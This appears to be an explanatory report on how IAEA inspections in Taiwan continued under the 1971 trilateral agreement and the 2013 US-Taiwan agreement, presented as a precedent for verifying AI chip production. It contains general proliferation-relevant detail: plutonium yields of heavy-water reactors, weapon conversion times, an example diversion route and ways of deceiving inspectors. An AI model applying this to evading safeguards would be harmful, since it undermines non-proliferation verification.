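# IAEA safeguards in Taiwan under the agreement with the United States, and what they imply for verifying chip production

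## What safeguards are and how Taiwan came to stand outside the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. It normally does so under agreements with recognised states, but Taiwan is an exception. Taiwan lost its place in the Agency in December 1971, and only 12 governments still have formal diplomatic relations with it, according to Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026). Inspectors have nonetheless kept working there for more than fifty years, under an agreement that the Agency, Taiwan and the United States signed that month.

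The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 191 states with safeguards agreements in force. Taiwan appears only in a footnote to that number, as "And Taiwan, China", and in a second footnote the Agency disclaims any opinion on the legal status of any territory. The inspections look routine. *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan*, published by Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, lists 108 person-days of visits between July 2024 and June 2025, at three nuclear power stations, a university and the national atomic research institute. Inspectors spent two of those person-days, on 2 May 2025, checking the design of a research reactor that has not run since 1988.

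### How inspectors keep account of nuclear material

Safeguards are the record-keeping, reporting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nobody uses nuclear material for weapons. Most of the work is accountancy. The authorities first send the Agency the design of a facility: its layout, the form and quantity of the material inside, and the route the material takes through the building. The Agency uses this to divide the site into areas and to choose the points at which it will measure. The operator then keeps a running account for each area and the authorities report from it. Inspectors compare the records with the reports, count what is there and take samples for analysis. The sum at the end of each period is simple:

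material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

In a spent fuel pond, the difference between the amount of nuclear material recorded and the amount found should be exactly zero, because the material sits in assemblies that an inspector can count. Accounting is harder at a plant that dissolves fuel or handles powder. Every measurement there carries some error, so the difference is seldom zero, and an operator might take amounts too small to distinguish from the error.

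Inspectors also stay for only a day or two. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists ways someone could try to deceive them, including falsifying records, using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another site for the length of the inspection. Inspectors rely mainly on seals and cameras to counter this. A seal reveals whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records what moved in the meantime, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again on each visit. The Agency aims to make early detection likely enough to deter a government from trying, though it does not offer absolute assurance.

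The Agency bases the scale of this effort on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which it cannot exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive being made. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For high-enriched uranium, in which at least a fifth of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope. Both figures include an allowance for losses in conversion and manufacture, so a bomb can contain less, as did the one dropped on Nagasaki, which held about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

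The time a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components matters as much as the quantity it holds, because inspectors have to check more often when that time is shorter. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else prepared would need seven to ten days starting from plutonium metal, one to three weeks from a pure plutonium compound, and one to three months from plutonium still inside used fuel.

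### Listed items or everything in the territory

The kind of agreement determines how much of a country's nuclear activity the inspectors may look at. Item-specific safeguards apply only to listed items, such as a particular reactor, its fuel, its heavy water and perhaps some equipment. The government promises not to use these items for any military purpose, and the Agency checks that it keeps the promise. If the government builds another laboratory with its own equipment and uranium, and none of this is on the list, the inspectors have no right to go in, and the government can keep the laboratory secret without breaking the safeguards agreement.

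Full-scope safeguards close that gap, at least on paper, because the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful activities in its territory. An undeclared stock of uranium or plutonium is therefore a breach in itself. The Agency also plans differently under the two kinds of agreement. When an agreement covers only listed items, the Agency's analysts work out how someone could divert or misuse those items. Under a full-scope agreement, they work out every plausible way the state could get enough material for a weapon, including from secret plants.

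By the end of 2024 the IAEA was applying safeguards under item-specific agreements in only three states, India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The trilateral agreement for Taiwan has the same legal form, though Taiwan has since accepted that everything nuclear on the island belongs on the agreement's list. The agreement is usually called the Safeguards Transfer Agreement, after a practice from the IAEA's early years, in which countries that exported reactors at first reserved the right to inspect them and later transferred that role to the IAEA.

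### Why a research reactor drew suspicion

The Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which Taiwan founded in 1968, is the island's only nuclear research institute. It has since given up uranium conversion, fuel fabrication, three research reactors, a small reprocessing facility and a plutonium-handling facility, according to papers the White House sent to Congress in January 2014. The same papers place INER under Taiwan's civilian Atomic Energy Council, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes the institute in its earlier years as "military-controlled". Formal and actual control may well have differed, since INER's deputy director in the late 1980s was an army colonel.

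The Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR), INER's largest machine, was a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor that Canada sold to the institute in 1969. It started up in 1973 and supplied neutrons for research but generated no electricity. The historian William Burr points out in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (2007) that it was the same model as the reactor that had fuelled India's first nuclear test in 1974.

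That resemblance alarmed people because a heavy-water reactor can make plutonium for weapons without enriched fuel. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction, and only 0.7% uranium-235, which does. Most power reactors therefore need enriched fuel, which has a larger share of uranium-235. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. A country with such a reactor needs no enrichment plant and no foreign supplier of enriched fuel. As the reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and decays in two steps into plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb designers want. If the operator takes the fuel out early, little of the plutonium has turned into heavier isotopes that make a weapon harder to build.

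By a common rule of thumb, this type of reactor produces a little under one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. At 40 megawatts for 250 days a year, that comes to between 9 and 10 kilograms, or slightly more than one significant quantity. A 1972 American intelligence estimate, which Burr published, was that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The two figures are consistent if a weapon takes around 5 kilograms, which is less than the Agency's threshold.

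Plutonium can't be used in a bomb while it is still in used fuel, because it is mixed with uranium and with fission products so radioactive that nobody can handle the fuel without heavy shielding. Reprocessing separates the plutonium chemically, which cuts the IAEA's estimate of the time needed to make a weapon from months to weeks. In one route to a bomb that the IAEA gives as an example, a state diverts used fuel it has declared, secretly reprocesses it at a declared facility, and converts the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. An institute with both a reactor and a separation laboratory could carry out most of these steps.

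None of this proves that Taiwan intended to build weapons. Research reactors have ordinary scientific uses, several countries reprocess fuel for their power stations, and a government with a growing nuclear industry could say that it wanted chemists trained in reprocessing. But a plant far too small to serve a power programme can still separate 8 kilograms of plutonium, so the modest scale of Taiwan's facilities was not reassuring. The history was also worrying. NTI traces the military's nuclear research to an institute that Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, ordered set up shortly after mainland China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. The United States made Taiwan stop weapons-related work twice, in 1976 to 1978 and again in 1988.

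### How Taiwan lost its seat

The government in Taipei calls itself the Republic of China. It ruled the mainland until 1949, when it lost a civil war to the Communists and withdrew to Taiwan. The Communists founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing that year. Each government claimed to be the only lawful one for all of China, and for the next two decades the government in Taipei held the Chinese seat at the United Nations.

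Taiwan's nuclear programme began like that of any other state. Taiwan started civil nuclear cooperation with the United States in 1955. It joined the IAEA on 10 September 1957, according to Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. It signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970. The treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire them, and to conclude an agreement with the IAEA that puts all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards.

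Taiwan never concluded a full-scope safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the standard text for these agreements only on 20 April 1971. On 25 October that year, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which gave China's seat to the People's Republic, and the IAEA's Board followed in December. Given a little more time, Taiwan would probably have signed the standard agreement, but the IAEA no longer recognized a state in Taipei that it could sign with. The People's Republic did not itself join the IAEA until 1984.

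Taiwan did have safeguards on particular items. The best example is the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency and the Republic* (1969), which dealt with the Canadian research reactor (TRR) and took effect on 13 October 1969. According to the White House papers, Taiwan had asked for safeguards on the reactor, its associated research facilities, and their fuel and heavy water. An agreement of this sort gave inspectors access to the TRR but did not entitle them to search for unlisted plants.

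When Beijing later joined the NPT, it described Taipei's ratification as "illegal". Taiwan has declared that it will go on abiding by the treaty, which commits it not to build nuclear weapons, and the United States regards it as bound. But Taiwan lacked the agreement with the IAEA that other parties to the treaty have, which lets outsiders check that they are keeping this commitment.

Taiwan's standing fell again on 1 January 1979, when the United States established diplomatic relations with Beijing and stopped recognising the Republic of China as the government of China. Washington still wanted to trade with Taiwan and control American nuclear exports. A few months later Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which applies American laws that refer to foreign nations to Taiwan as well. Official dealings go through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a private non-profit corporation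 that acts for the US government. Taiwan set up a counterpart, now called the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) in Washington. AIT and TECRO sign agreements in place of the two governments, and government officials then carry them out. For nuclear matters, the White House papers list the US departments of State and Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among those acting for AIT, and the Atomic Energy Council as acting for TECRO.

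That device works between two parties that both want it to, but it does not get Taiwan into treaties with many members. The White House papers note that Taiwan's political status keeps it out of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the four multilateral groups that coordinate export controls, even where it has volunteered to follow their rules.

An international agreement to verify the production of AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, would face the same obstacle. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, so a treaty open only to recognised states would leave out the place where inspectors would have the most chips to count. The nuclear inspections show how outsiders have gained access to Taiwan without such a treaty.

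## Writing an agreement that covers every nuclear item on the island

The inspectors' legal basis is an agreement of 33 short sections, signed in Vienna on 6 December 1971 and reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). It was meant only to have the IAEA take over inspections of American nuclear exports from the United States, and it made no general provision for uranium or equipment from anywhere else. Officials later extended it to everything nuclear on the island because they had no prospect of getting a new agreement.

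### From American inspectors to the IAEA

The United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear items under a cooperation agreement of 18 July 1955. Taiwan promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, and the United States kept the right to check. Both governments wanted the IAEA to take over the checks as soon as practicable, and on 21 September 1964 they signed a first agreement with the Agency, published as INFCIRC/72 in its "information circular" series. The trilateral agreement of 1971, INFCIRC/158, replaced the 1964 agreement on the day it was signed and took over its list of items, so inspections continued without a break. The 1971 agreement is the one now in force, though it is sometimes misdated to 1964.

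The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the new agreement on 23 February 1971, eight months before the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing. Van Doren (1972) concluded in *Background Materials on US Policy Toward a ROC Reprocessing Plant*, a memorandum for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that the Board would approve no further agreements with Taipei, whether or not the United States was a party. From then on, anything officials wanted had to fit within the existing agreement.

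### What the three parties promised

Under section 2, Taiwan promises not to use any material, equipment or facility on the inventory, the list of items to which the IAEA applies safeguards, "in such a way as to further any military purpose". This rules out fuelling a submarine as well as making a bomb. But the promise covers an item only while it is on the inventory. The United States makes a matching promise for plutonium and enriched uranium that it receives back from Taiwan, and the IAEA undertakes to check both promises "so far as it is able".

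Section 6 suspends, rather than cancels, the American right to inspect an item while it is listed. Under section 7, if the Board decides that the IAEA can no longer make sure an item is free of military use, the item automatically drops off the inventory and the American right revives. The IAEA may then give the United States, on request, whatever information it holds about the item, so that American inspectors would not start from nothing. Taiwan's promise under section 2 then lapses, but its older promise of peaceful use under the cooperation agreement remains.

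Under this arrangement, which diplomats call fallback safeguards, inspection rights pass to the United States if the IAEA stops applying safeguards. Taiwan therefore has little to gain from obstructing the IAEA, since American inspectors would probably replace the international ones.

### How an item gets onto the inventory

When American nuclear goods reach Taiwan, the two governments jointly notify the IAEA, normally within two weeks. They describe the chemical composition, form and quantity of the material, or the type and capacity of the equipment, and identify the sender and the receiver. They can instead report consignments of up to one metric ton of natural uranium every three months. The IAEA then has 30 days to reply that it has listed the goods or that it cannot safeguard them.

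Joint notification protects against omissions. Taiwan cannot leave an American reactor off the list unnoticed, because the United States also has to report it. The IAEA sends both governments a copy of the inventory every twelve months, so they can check it against their own records.

The inventory for Taiwan has three categories:

- **Category I** holds the American equipment and material, the plutonium and other fissionable material that Taiwan makes with them, and any other nuclear material that Taiwan processes or uses in them.
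- **Category II** holds facilities that contain Category I equipment or material, for as long as they contain it.
- **Category III** holds nuclear material that would belong in Category I but that the Agency has exempted from safeguards, or on which it has suspended them.

Safeguards therefore extend to items used with material or equipment that is already covered. Canadian uranium joins Category I once Taiwan puts it into an American reactor. A Taiwanese-built laboratory joins Category II when it receives American fuel, and may come off the list when the fuel is removed. Taiwan must notify the Agency and wait for its answer before moving Category I material or equipment into a facility that the Agency has not yet accepted.

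Plutonium needs its own rule because it forms inside reactor fuel instead of arriving in a shipment. Under section 12, Taiwan uses its regular reports to declare the plutonium it has produced, but the plutonium counts as listed from the moment it forms. Taiwan therefore could not argue that new plutonium was free of safeguards until the next report was due. Nobody can weigh plutonium inside a working reactor, so the operator calculates the amount from how the reactor has run. The IAEA may check that calculation, and if the parties disagree, the IAEA's figure applies until they settle the matter.

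### Breach, duration and the separate agreement for the research reactor

If the Board finds that a government has broken the agreement, section 23 requires it to call on that government to put things right at once. If the government fails to do so within a reasonable time, the Board may use the penalties in the IAEA's Statute. These include suspending a member's rights, which is no threat to Taiwan because it has had none since December 1971. The Agency may also be freed from its duty to apply safeguards for as long as it cannot do so effectively. On its own, that would reward the offender with fewer inspections, so it makes sense only together with section 7, under which the United States resumes safeguards.

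Section 33 is the weakest clause. The trilateral agreement lasts only as long as the cooperation agreement between the United States and Taiwan, and any of the three parties, including the IAEA, can end it sooner on six months' notice. In either case, the agreement stays in force for plutonium and other fissionable material produced under it until the IAEA formally ends safeguards on that material.

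The drafters left a way to renew the arrangement by defining the cooperation agreement as the one of 1955 "or a new superseding agreement for cooperation". The United States and Taiwan signed a replacement in April 1972, after Taiwan had lost its seat. Van Doren noted that the new agreement came under the trilateral one automatically, so the Board did not have to vote again.

The Canadian-built TRR had its own 1969 agreement (INFCIRC/133). It has much in common with the trilateral agreement, including a ban on military use, an inventory and automatic coverage of the plutonium produced. It seems more durable, because it depends on no other agreement and lasts until the Agency has ended safeguards on the reactor and its material. But only Taiwan and the IAEA signed it. Although Canada may report its shipments to the Agency, the agreement gives it no right to inspect if the Agency leaves.

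Van Doren saw this as the more dangerous position. Although the agreement looked stronger on paper, Canada had no safeguards agreement of its own with Taiwan to fall back on, and presumably could not conclude one because it no longer recognised the government in Taipei. Van Doren recommended that the United States prepare contingency plans for safeguarding the reactor, which was the one best suited to making weapons plutonium.

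### What the text left out

The trilateral agreement and the one for the TRR were both item-specific, so neither would apply if Taiwan used uranium from a third country in a plant it had designed and equipped itself.

West Germany ran into this gap in November 1972, when a German firm hoped to supply parts and design work for a reprocessing plant. *German Inquiry Regarding Safeguards* (Brewster, 1972) records an enquiry from the German embassy in Washington. The German government believed existing safeguards would be adequate because the fuel entering the plant would come from reactors supplied by the United States or Canada and would already be subject to inspection.

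Van Doren thought this was wrong because a German plant would fall into Category II, so the IAEA could inspect it only while it held American material. Between batches of that material, Taiwan could process other fuel there without the IAEA seeing it. Fuel from the TRR was the obvious worry, since the agreement covering that reactor might not last. Safeguards would cover everything the plant processed only if it contained American equipment, and Van Doren did not want the United States to supply any because he did not want Taiwan to have the plant at all.

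### Treating every supplier as the United States

The gap also caused a commercial problem. Other exporters were also obliged to require safeguards on what they sold, but no agreement let the IAEA apply safeguards to a direct sale from, say, Australia to Taiwan. Read literally, the text gave the United States a monopoly on nuclear sales to Taiwan. According to the Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, the State Department analysis among the White House papers of January 2014, the United States had decided more than thirty years before then not to exploit this.

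The solution was for the United States to count other countries' exports to Taiwan as its own supply under the cooperation agreement and report them to the IAEA on that basis, even if they had never entered US territory. The trilateral agreement covers transfers "directly or indirectly" from the United States, and a shipment straight from Europe to Taiwan barely fits even the word "indirectly". But the two governments that notify the Agency agreed on the description, the Agency accepted it, and no party had a reason to object.

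The United States attached conditions because it did not want competitors to use its agreement to undercut American firms, or to leave the United States with the burdens of their sales. According to Part V of the Statement, it made arrangements on the terms of supply with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

West Germany made a second enquiry in 1980, when German companies wanted to build reactors in Taiwan. IAEA officials told the German government that it could add its exports to the trilateral inventory. Documents published by Burr show that this raised a new question in Washington, because nobody had settled the conditions on which a foreign supplier could add "major new facilities". In August 1980 officials from three US agencies drafted conditions. Under their draft, the United States and Taiwan would both have to approve each addition,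 Taiwan's existing non-proliferation assurances would apply to the German goods, and the governments would have to work out what to do about used fuel, breaches and fallback safeguards.

The resulting exchange of letters, dated 5 November 1981, appears in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1989). The reactor maker Kraftwerk Union (KWU) hoped to supply the Taiwan Power Company's seventh and eighth reactors, their fuel and a plant for making fuel. The United States agreed to bring all of this under its cooperation agreement, which would put it on the inventory.

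Under the German fallback arrangement, KWU and the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe were to set up a private company, which the letters call "the Entity". If the IAEA stopped applying safeguards for any reason, this company would have the right to review the design of the facilities, demand records, and send staff wherever they needed to go to account for the material. It could also require Taiwan to return the goods in the same circumstances as the United States could. If Taiwan obstructed the company, the German government would withdraw KWU's export licence, effective as soon as it notified KWU.

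The letters do not explain why Bonn wanted a company to do this. West Germany had opened relations with Beijing in 1972, so it probably could not send government inspectors to Taiwan or sign an agreement with its authorities. The United States had dealt with the same problem in 1979 by setting up AIT to act in its place. Nobody ever used the German version. Countryman (2014) told the US Senate in *Administration Policy Related to Agreements for Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation* that American companies supplied all of Taiwan's power reactors.

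Taiwan could also make nuclear items itself, so covering exports from third countries was not enough. In 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan place all its present and future nuclear facilities under the cooperation agreement, and Taiwan came to accept that everything nuclear on the island would be treated as American, whatever its origin. The IAEA could then safeguard all of it under the trilateral agreement. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Squassoni, 2014), a statement to the same Senate committee, called the result "the functional equivalent" of full-scope safeguards under the NPT.

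Taiwan's safeguards were equivalent to full-scope safeguards in practice, but the State Department's lawyers could find "no apparent legal obligation" on Taiwan to accept full-scope safeguards, apart from Taiwan's own view of its duties under the NPT. The inspectors' access therefore depended on a policy that Taiwan had accepted and, in principle, might drop.

### The 2013 agreement

The United States had a reason to fix this because the 1972 cooperation agreement was due to expire in 2014, after a fixed term of 42 years. Under section 33, most of the trilateral agreement would have ended with it. AIT and TECRO, its Taiwanese counterpart, signed a successor to the 1972 agreement on 20 December 2013. It took effect on 22 June 2014, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Taiwan-U.S.*, a page on Taiwan's nuclear agreements with Washington.

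The new text is a 123 agreement, named after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that requires such an agreement before significant nuclear exports. Since 1978, American law has required these agreements to include full-scope safeguards for countries without nuclear weapons. They must also give the United States the right to demand its goods back if the other party tests a nuclear device or ends IAEA safeguards. The agreement with Taiwan contains these terms and several written for the island's situation.

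Article 15.2 keeps the trilateral agreement in force with one sentence, in which AIT and TECRO agree to regard their text as a "new superseding agreement for cooperation", the phrase from the 1971 definition. This works because the trilateral agreement lasts as long as the cooperation agreement or its successor. The IAEA signed nothing new, and its Board did not have to take a position on Taiwan.

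The 2013 agreement also has an indefinite term, though either party can end it on one year's notice. Squassoni noted that it was the first such American agreement to specify an indefinite duration, and suspected that open-ended terms were a way around Congress, which can otherwise review an agreement when it comes up for renewal. Countryman defended the choice by saying that this agreement did more than enable American trade. His argument is convincing for Taiwan, if not for other partners. When a fixed term runs out elsewhere, trade with the United States may stop, but in Taiwan most international inspections would also lose their legal basis.

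Under Article 7, Taiwan gives up enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production and the making of fuel that contains plutonium. The ban also applies to anyone in the territory who acts with the authorities' authorisation or knowledge. Some American officials and commentators saw such promises as a "gold standard" to ask of other countries. Squassoni doubted that Taiwan's consent would set much of a precedent, because Taiwan depended on American supply, had a record of secret nuclear work and planned to phase out nuclear power.

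Article 10 makes the earlier practice a duty. Cooperation requires IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities in Taiwan's territory or under its control anywhere. Applying the trilateral agreement to all of them meets this requirement. Taiwan must also accept the measures in the Additional Protocol, which give the IAEA wider powers to find undeclared activity. It had already accepted these measures by letter in 1998.

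Section 1 of the Agreed Minute, an annex with the same legal force as the agreement, brought all nuclear material, heavy water and reactor equipment in Taiwan's nuclear activities under the agreement when it took effect, "as though" the United States had transferred them. From then on, nobody may make such items in Taiwan or bring them in without the prior written consent of both AIT and TECRO, and anything they approve comes under the agreement too. In the White House papers, the State Department's Statement quotes the clause as requiring only AIT's consent, but the signed text requires both. The practical difference is small because the United States has a veto either way.

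According to Part V of the Statement, the consent procedure also lets the United States see every proposed foreign sale and make sure that it is not itself "economically disadvantaged". But the Minute forbids either party to use the agreement to gain an unfair commercial advantage. A foreign company refused consent would have trouble proving the motive for the refusal.

The agreement expands the fallback safeguards of 1971. If either party learns that the IAEA is not applying safeguards, or is about to stop, Article 10.4 requires both to consult and immediately set up a replacement of equivalent strength, with or without the Agency. In the meantime, Section 2 of the Minute allows AIT to review the design of facilities, require records and reports, visit all places necessary to account for the material, and install its own instruments. The inspectors must be acceptable to TECRO, which may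 not refuse them unreasonably and may send its own people with them.

These rights apply to goods transferred under the agreement and to what Taiwan makes with them. Because section 1 of the Minute counts everything as transferred, the American backup covers the same items as the IAEA's inspections.

Under Article 11, the United States may stop cooperating and demand the return of everything it transferred, along with the plutonium produced, if Taiwan seriously violates the main controls, ends or seriously violates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, or explodes a nuclear device. The United States would have to pay fair market value for what is returned. It must also consider whether a violation was deliberate and, if it was not and seems fixable, try to give Taiwan a reasonable time to fix it. According to the Statement, the United States does not need Taiwan's consent to exercise this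 right, even with these requirements.

### One load of fuel, from mine to storage pond

Taiwan's fuel supply when the agreement took effect shows how these clauses work together. Australia and Canada provided most of the natural uranium, the companies Urenco, Areva and USEC enriched it, and American factories made all the fuel.

Suppose the Taiwan Power Company orders 20 tonnes of fuel containing 4.5% uranium-235, from Australian uranium enriched in Europe. Natural uranium contains 0.71%, and an enrichment plant might leave 0.25% in its waste. The amount the mine has to supply is then:

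natural uranium = 20 tonnes × (4.5 − 0.25) ÷ (0.71 − 0.25) ≈ 185 tonnes

About 165 tonnes remain in Europe as enrichment waste, and 20 tonnes go on to the United States. Taiwan's inventory does not yet include any of this fuel, because none has reached the island.

AIT and TECRO must consent in writing before the fuel enters Taiwan, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license the export. During licensing for an earlier shipment, the Coordination Council for North American Affairs, then Taiwan's office in Washington, sent AIT a letter confirming that the material would be subject to all the terms of the cooperation agreement and identifying the Taiwan Power Company as the final recipient (*The end-user's confirmation for export license XSNM02480 and XSNM02481*, 1989).

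When the fuel lands, an inspector from Taiwan's regulator accompanies it from the pier to the power station. Taiwan and the United States then have two weeks to notify the IAEA, which has 30 days to reply. The fuel enters Category I on the date of that reply, so it could be on the island for about six weeks before it is formally listed. The reactor is already in Category I because an American company supplied it. If the fuel is kept in a Taiwanese-built store, the store belongs in Category II while the fuel is there.

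Australia also has an interest in the fuel. According to the Nuclear Safety Commission, an administrative arrangement between AIT and TECRO sets out how to report third-party uranium in Taiwan, following diplomatic notes between the United States and Australia, Canada and the European Commission. The United States thus acts as the intermediary between Taiwan and suppliers that have no nuclear agreement with Taiwan. Even if a European factory had made the fuel and shipped it directly to Taiwan, it would have entered the inventory as American supply.

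Fuel of this kind is roughly 1% plutonium when it leaves the reactor, so the 20 tonnes would then contain about 200 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 times the IAEA's significant quantity. All of that plutonium is listed from the moment it forms. The company calculates the amount and reports it through the regulator, and the IAEA can check the figure.

The fuel then goes into a storage pond and stays in Category I. Taiwan may not reprocess it, but the Agreed Minute gives advance permission to send it to France for storage or reprocessing. The Taiwan Power Company had been considering this since at least 1998 because its ponds were filling up. TECRO must give AIT 30 days' notice and wait for confirmation that the material will be under suitable controls in Europe. The IAEA must be satisfied with the safeguards there before the fuel comes off Taiwan's inventory. Any plutonium that France separates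 can return to Taiwan only if the United States agrees in writing.

The IAEA could withdraw while the fuel is in the pond. If the Board decides that the Agency can no longer do its work, the fuel is removed from the inventory under section 7. If the Agency gives six months' notice, the trilateral agreement ends for most items but continues for the plutonium. In either case, AIT can send inspectors to the power station, the 2013 agreement's ban on military use remains, and AIT and TECRO must arrange replacement safeguards at once.

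The next load of fuel would be in more doubt. Countryman told the Senate that if the trilateral agreement ended, the IAEA could keep safeguarding existing nuclear material but not new material, and that all trade requiring safeguards would stop unless the parties made another agreement. His account gives the Agency a somewhat larger role than section 33 does, since that section preserves its role only for fissionable material produced under the agreement. Article 10.4 allows safeguards "solely between" the two sides, but American inspections may not satisfy the NPT, which requires exporters to supply nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards.

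US officials had worried about that in 1972. According to Van Doren, their internal position was that American safeguards would be legally sufficient, because Taiwan had done all it could to meet the requirement and had been prevented by events beyond anyone's control. He still expected other countries to accuse the United States of breaking the treaty. Australia would also have to decide whether American inspections were adequate safeguards for its uranium.

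### Where the design can fail

The inventory is built from notifications, so it works well for tracking exported goods. The load of fuel above involved an exporter, a licensing office and a shipping record. There would be none of these for uranium that Taiwan might recover from local sources and process in a laboratory it built itself. Joint notification would not help either, because the United States cannot report material it does not know about.

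The 2013 agreement makes such a laboratory illegal. It would violate the consent rule in the Minute and very likely the ban on sensitive facilities, and the United States could use its rights under Article 11. It is less clear whether the IAEA could act. Its Board can respond to violations of the trilateral agreement, but that agreement requires notification of transfers from the United States. Lawyers could argue over whether something that nobody transferred counts as a transfer because two other parties have agreed to treat it as one. A government can also hide items it has a legal duty to declare. To find them, inspectors need access beyond the listed sites or a tip from someone who knows where to look.

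The rules on components leave a smaller gap. Complete reactors, pressure vessels and main coolant pumps count as equipment and come under the agreement automatically. Other parts from a third country or from Taiwan's own workshops still need prior consent if they are for nuclear use, but they join the agreement's inventory only if AIT asks, so someone in Washington has to recognise that a part matters.

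Dependence on a single bilateral relationship is harder to fix. Either Washington or Taipei can end the cooperation agreement on a year's notice, and most of the IAEA's authority would end with it. Article 15.4 would keep the main controls, including the fallback safeguards, in force for as long as any item they cover remains in Taiwan. But the fallback inspectors are American, so if relations broke down badly enough to end the agreement, the backup would rely on cooperation between the same two governments.

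The threat to take goods back also weakens with time. It was strongest when Taiwan needed a steady supply of fuel for six power reactors. Squassoni called the cooperation agreement critical to Taiwan's nuclear power programme for as long as Taiwan intended to run those reactors, but its leaders had already decided to phase them out. The used fuel, which contains plutonium, will remain on the island long after the last reactor stops needing new fuel.

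No wording could protect the arrangement against a change in who governs Taiwan. Van Doren observed in 1972 that if Beijing took control of the island, even the American safeguards would end, and Beijing would get the nuclear plants and their plutonium "free of charge".

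## Keeping inspections going after Taiwan lost its seat

Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA signed the trilateral agreement on 6 December 1971. Three days later the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that the People's Republic was the rightful representative of China. The Agency now had inspection duties in a territory whose government it no longer recognised, and for most of 1972 officials and diplomats in Vienna argued over whether inspectors could still go there.

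### The Board's decision of 9 December 1971

Fischer, who handled the Agency's external relations from 1957 to 1981, recalls in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the question of who should represent China came up at every session of the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states. The Soviet Union, its allies and many non-aligned countries wanted Taipei's delegates out, and the issue grew more divisive as more Western governments recognised Beijing.

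In 1970 the Conference accepted the credentials of Taipei's delegate because the UN General Assembly had left Taipei in its seat in 1969. A 1970 IAEA resolution cites a 1950 UN recommendation that other bodies should take account of the Assembly's attitude in such cases. This practice protected Taiwan only as long as it had enough votes in the Assembly.

On 27 September 1971, the IAEA's General Conference elected seven members to the Board of Governors for two years. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1971) lists both Romania and "China", which still meant Taipei. Four weeks later, the UN General Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to seat the People's Republic. The resolution, as published by the United Nations (1971), also expelled Chiang Kai-shek's representatives from their place at the UN "and in all the organizations related to it". Fischer points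 out that the Assembly had no power to expel anyone from another agency, so for the IAEA this amounted to a recommendation. The Board followed it on 9 December, on Romania's initiative.

The IAEA's *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1972) describes the Board's resolution as "similar" to the UN's. The UN text decides who represents China but has no clause on agreements that Taipei had already signed. If the Board's resolution followed that text closely, it left the secretariat, the Agency's permanent staff, to work out which dealings with Taiwan had to stop.

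The secretariat stopped nearly everything else. During 1972 it ended technical cooperation and research support on the island, where the research contracts it had awarded or renewed in 1971 came to only $18,500, out of about $698,000 worldwide. According to Fischer, it also broke off talks with Taipei on the full-scope safeguards agreement that the NPT required. But the annual report lists both existing safeguards agreements, the trilateral one and the one for the TRR, as in force on 30 June 1972.

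Beijing could have sent a delegate at once but did not. The report for that year still lists "China" on the Board, but Fischer writes that the People's Republic did not formally respond to the decision until 1983.

### The argument over the first inspection

The Romanian embassy in Vienna followed the dispute closely in secret telegrams to Bucharest. Romania had sponsored the resolution and wanted the Agency to apply it in full. Much of the telegrams' content is second-hand, from conversations with IAEA officials and other diplomats. They are better evidence of what people were arguing than of what anyone privately intended.

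The first disagreement was about publishing the trilateral agreement. On 15 March the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) told Bucharest that the secretariat had issued the text under American pressure, and had held it back until after a Board meeting on 29 February so that governors would not debate inspections. The Agency's lawyers reportedly held that agreements signed before the December resolution remained valid until the Board decided otherwise. If nobody objected to the published text, they would treat that as acceptance. Opponents of inspection would therefore have to bring the matter to the Board and win.

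The Romanian embassy in Vienna thought that Sigvard Eklund, the Swedish Director General, normally favoured cutting ties with Taiwan and might be waiting for reactions that would force the Board to give him instructions. Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*, named the IAEA officials who wanted inspections to continue, including John Hall, the American deputy director general, and Rometsch, the inspector general. Sugihara, the Japanese head of the legal department, made clear that his government thought its own security would suffer if inspections ended. The United States and Canada were also pressing for inspections to continue.

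Aninoiu also reported an argument that the Agency had to inspect because Taiwan had signed the NPT. This was weaker than the lawyers' case, because the NPT gives inspectors no access until a government concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and Taiwan's talks on one had collapsed. Only the existing agreements gave the Agency a firm legal basis for inspections.

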